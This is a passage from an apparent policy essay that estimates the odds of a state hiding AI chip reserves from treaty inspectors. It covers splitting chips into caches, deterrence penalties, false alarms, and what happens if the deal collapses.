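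A reserve of 500,000 running chips has about a 6 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years if inspectors face some obstruction. This is close to the AI Futures Project's figure of less than 10 per cent for its covert project. The match is weak support for either number, because the group's figure also depends on the project making fast progress, and the 6 per cent depends on guesses for u and a.

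The estimate depends most on access. Starting from the middle of the table, changing only the access factor moves the chance of staying hidden for five years between 71 and 13 per cent, while changing only size and use moves it between 71 and 25 per cent. The historical median matters less. The middle figure would be 42 per cent if the median were eight years, and 61 per cent if it were 14, as it would be if three permanently secret programmes were added to the 12 known ones.

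This would change if many more reserves stayed secret permanently. If half of all reserves were impossible to find however good the access, every figure in the table would be at least 50 per cent. That seems too pessimistic for a large reserve whose chips are running, but it is more plausible for a few thousand chips in storage, especially if only a handful of people know about them.

Better technology could also make small reserves (the top row of the table) matter more. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects that a computer in a university laboratory may one day be able to train an AI that needs a city-sized data centre today. He argues that countries that distrust each other could then no longer make a reliable deal, because any of them might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

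### Ten caches

A state could also split its reserve. Suppose it hides its chips in ten equal caches, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay hidden is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so inspectors have a 65 per cent chance of exposing the violation. On average, however, the state keeps 90 per cent of its chips.

If the state kept all its chips at one site with the same 10 per cent risk, it would also keep 90 per cent of them on average. But it would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding exposure altogether and a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole reserve. Splitting the chips makes it much more likely that some will be found, but almost impossible that all will be. In practice, smaller caches would probably be harder to find, which favours splitting. Developers are also getting better at training one AI across several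 data centres, so a state might not have to bring the chips back together to use them.

Finding one cache may help inspectors find the rest, since the same officials may have arranged the transport or kept the records. If each remaining cache then had a 50 per cent chance of being found, the state would still keep about 62 per cent of the reserve on average.

Exposure may be enough if the aim is deterrence. A cautious government will not cheat if the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. The penalty has to be about one and a half times the gain if the chance of exposure is 65 per cent, and ten times the gain if the chance is 10 per cent. MIRI's team would allow penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of a country's AI infrastructure.

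But a commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* points out that this argument works only if an alarm means cheating. If an honest country has 100 warehouses, each with a 1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 per cent, almost the same as the chance of finding at least one of the ten real caches. Inspectors would have to confirm that a warehouse held undeclared chips before anyone imposed a penalty, and a government with something to hide could delay them.

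Critics of Plan A also point out that an official has to decide whether missing chips are a clerical error or part of a covert project, possibly while the government is keen to save the agreement. At Al Hakam, for example, inspectors cleared the plant in one report despite its suspicious buildings. More cameras would not have helped much, since the inspectors were already looking at the right site.

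The gain from cheating may also be larger than it looks. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China could benefit from joining the deal and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the deal would slow American progress. This is a fair objection to the claim that a project with a 10 per cent chance of success isn't worth attempting, but it overlooks what China could lose if the project were discovered, including the deal itself.

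How other countries punish a violation also affects how much the remaining hidden chips matter. Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its data centres before the other could seize them, then fall back on a smaller stock of chips agreed in advance. If that stock were 5 million H100-equivalents for each country, a surviving secret reserve of 450,000 would give the cheating country 9 per cent more than its rival. While the deal lasted, the same reserve would have been less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's total.
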